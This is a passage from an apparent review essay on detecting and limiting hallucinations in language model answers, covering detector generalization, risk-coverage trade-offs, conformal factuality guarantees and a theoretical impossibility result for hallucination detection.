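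Monitors that use different kinds of evidence should share fewer errors than a panel of similar judges. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) found that no type of detector was best on all its tests. Probes and measures of uncertainty did better on mathematics problems than a method that alters keywords in the question. Checking against evidence was highly competitive when reference information was available.

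A different kind of check can be valuable even if it rarely changes the result. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that an average correlation can hide benefits concentrated in a small group of questions. It cites a system that uses a logic solver only when five models split three to two, so the solver has the deciding vote.

The premise about shared errors is therefore well supported for panels of language models. But the studies of judge panels do not show how often a probe and a search-based checker miss the same errors. Both probably do worse on obscure facts, so assuming that their misses are independent would be optimistic.

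### When the questions change

An operator usually measures a monitor's recall on one set of answers and then uses the monitor on another. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested detectors that read a model's activations and found that none did better than chance on unfamiliar data sets. The paper adds that this result doesn't prove such detectors are impossible.

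Obeso and colleagues got much better results, with probes that also worked on unfamiliar medical questions and on other models' answers. They conclude that the probes mostly detect features of factuality that models share. One likely reason they did better is that their probes target only invented details, while the detectors that failed were meant to catch all kinds of hallucinations. The paper on those failures also recommends a narrower target.

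Even small changes can affect a monitor's false alarm rate. One system in *HALLMARK*, which gave GPT-5.1 the output of a rule-based checker with every reference, wrongly flagged 14% of genuine references in one public part of the benchmark and about 26% in another. Kim and colleagues also warn that companies can change the models they host, so a judge's accuracy can change even if the operator changes nothing.

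A recall or AUROC measured on several models together can also be misleading about any single model. *Grounding Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.924 when it pools answers from six models, but an average of 0.896 when it scores each model separately. The models' hallucination rates ranged from 9.3% to 55.8%, so a detector could raise its pooled AUROC just by recognising text typical of the models that hallucinate more.

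These tests show that detectors can get worse on new material. How quickly this happens in a live product, where questions usually change gradually, is still conjecture. Drift doesn't always increase the number of errors delivered, since the new questions could be easier. It mainly makes the old estimate of the residual error rate unreliable, which an operator can correct by labelling a fresh random sample.

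### Withholding more answers

One reply to the argument is that an operator can reduce the residual error rate by withholding more answers. A risk-coverage curve shows the trade-off between coverage, the share of answers delivered, and risk, the share of those that are wrong. Each possible cut-off for the monitor's score gives one point on the curve.

Here are four points on an invented curve for 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong.

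| Recall | False alarm rate | Answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 80% | 10% | 865 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 96% | 40% | 572 | 2 | 0.35% |
| 98% | 70% | 286 | 1 | 0.35% |

The last step halves the number of answers delivered but leaves the risk unchanged. By then, the monitor's scores no longer separate wrong answers from right ones, so a stricter cut-off removes both at the same rate. Errors that a model repeats confidently could flatten a real curve like this.

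A monitor could remove all errors by withholding every answer, but the product would then be useless. Whether the error rate is acceptable at a useful level of coverage depends on the product. A medical service might accept withholding 43% of answers to cut its error rate from 5% to 0.35%, while a general chatbot that withheld that many would probably lose its users.

Training a model to abstain involves a similar trade-off before monitoring begins. The remaining answers may then be harder to monitor, since the model has already withheld those that looked most doubtful.

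### A ceiling on errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a cut-off with a guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply it to answers that contain several claims. Their method removes doubtful claims instead of withholding the whole answer:

1. Collect model answers to a sample of questions, split them into claims and have people label each claim as correct or not.
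2. Give each claim a confidence score, for example the number of times it appears in five other answers to the same question.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that leaves only correct claims, and would still do so if raised.
4. Arrange the n cut-offs from lowest to highest. To make all the claims correct in a share 1 − α of answers, choose the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
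5. Remove every claim below that cut-off from new answers.

For a target of 80% with 50 labelled answers, the position is 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, rounded up to 41. If the new question comes from the same source as the sample, its required cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions among all the cut-offs. The chance that the 41st cut-off is strict enough is therefore at least 41 ÷ 51, or about 80.4%.

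The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the method then has to remove more claims. In GPT-4's biographies, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of fully correct answers from about 25% to 80% by removing about half of the claims. On questions from Google searches, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, removing about 10% of the claims produced a similar gain.

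In one example, GPT-4 wrote a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy. The filtered version still describes his work for *The Globe and Mail*, his books and his teaching. It leaves out his date and place of birth and a claim about three award nominations.

A guarantee of 80% still allows one answer in five to contain a false claim. A stricter guarantee needs more labelled answers, because the allowed error rate, α, can't be lower than 1 ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number of labelled answers. With 50 answers, the best possible guarantee is about 98%, and a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999. The cut-off would then have to be strict enough for the most difficult answer in the sample, which could leave very little text.

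The guarantee also applies only on average. If three quarters of questions are about famous people and 95% of those answers are fully correct, only 35% of the answers about obscure people need to be fully correct for an overall rate of 80%. The result can also vary with the labelled sample. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 answers in half, set the cut-off on one half and tested it on the other, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

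The mathematics depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled questions and the new one is equally likely. This holds when the labelled questions are a random sample from the same stream as the new one, but a change of model, topic or users can break it.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the assumption fails. They gave the models reference texts, set the cut-off using claims from GPT-4, and applied it to answers from Qwen3 4B. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was significant on mathematics problems.

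In another test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the correct claims in new answers with plausible false ones. The share of fully correct answers fell sharply as the number of false claims rose. Adding enough false claims to the labelled sample restored the guarantee, but many more answers then had all their claims removed.

The usual measure counts an answer with no claims left as correct, so Chen and colleagues also report how many answers keep at least one claim and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question. At strict targets, the method often produced empty or uninformative answers.

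A larger model is not necessarily better at scoring claims. When Qwen3 models did the scoring, the 0.6B version preserved useful answers as well as the 32B one. A model with 184 million parameters, trained to judge whether one text supports another, matched or beat the language models on biographies. The paper reports that this small model uses more than 100 times less computation than gpt-oss-20b, but the estimates in the paper's table show a difference of about 29 times for the same amount of text.

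Conformal methods therefore resolve part of the objection. They can limit how often errors remain if new questions resemble the labelled ones, but they do not eliminate those errors, and reducing them still has drawbacks.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Conformal methods need labelled examples of false claims. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that detecting hallucinations is impossible in general without such examples.

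In their mathematical model, the set of true statements is one of a possibly infinite list of candidate sets. The detector is given the list but isn't told which set is the true one. It receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the language model produces any given statement. After each step, it guesses whether the language model ever produces a false statement. The detector succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

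In a simple example of how a detector can fail, a language model produces every possible statement, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Either all the statements are true, or only the first n are, for some number n.

Suppose the detector receives statement 1 over and over. If that is the only true statement, the model hallucinates, so a successful detector must eventually flag the model as hallucinating. Once it does, it receives statement 2 repeatedly until it flags the model again, then statement 3, and so on forever. The detector eventually receives every statement, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinates, even though the detector flags it infinitely many times.

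True examples alone usually can't show a detector which statements are false, because they never rule out a larger set of truths. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed from true examples alone exactly when the true set can be identified from those examples. Mark Gold introduced that identification problem in 1967, and Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which collections of sets make it solvable, though few collections do.

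One example in the paper appears to be wrong. The paper claims that no detector exists for the collection made up of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. But the greatest common divisor of the examples a detector receives eventually identifies the true set. If the truths are the even numbers, for instance, the divisor is 2 once the number 2 appears. The mistake does not affect the theorem.

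Detection is always possible in this theoretical setting when the detector has labelled false statements. The detector receives every possible statement, labelled true or false, and checks whether the language model produces any of the false ones. If it does, the detector will find one after a finite number of steps; otherwise, the detector never raises an alarm.

Neither result shows how well a practical monitor can work. The impossibility result concerns a detector that must eventually be right for every candidate set, and a monitor with 99% recall would not contradict it. Real monitors can also use more than a list of true statements, such as web pages or the model's own uncertainty. Semantic entropy catches some errors without labelled examples, so Karbasi and colleagues overstate the need for labelled false statements when they call them "fundamentally necessary" for detection to succeed.

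The positive result is equally limited. Its detector recognises only false statements that someone has already labelled, and the theorem sets no limit on how many labels it needs before it recognises a false statement that the model produces. The detector also judges the model as a whole, without considering users' questions. Operators already know that today's language models sometimes hallucinate, but they need to know which answers are wrong.

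Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled false statements a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong. They also suggest studying whether a detector could identify when the share of hallucinations exceeds a chosen level, which is closer to what an operator would want to know.
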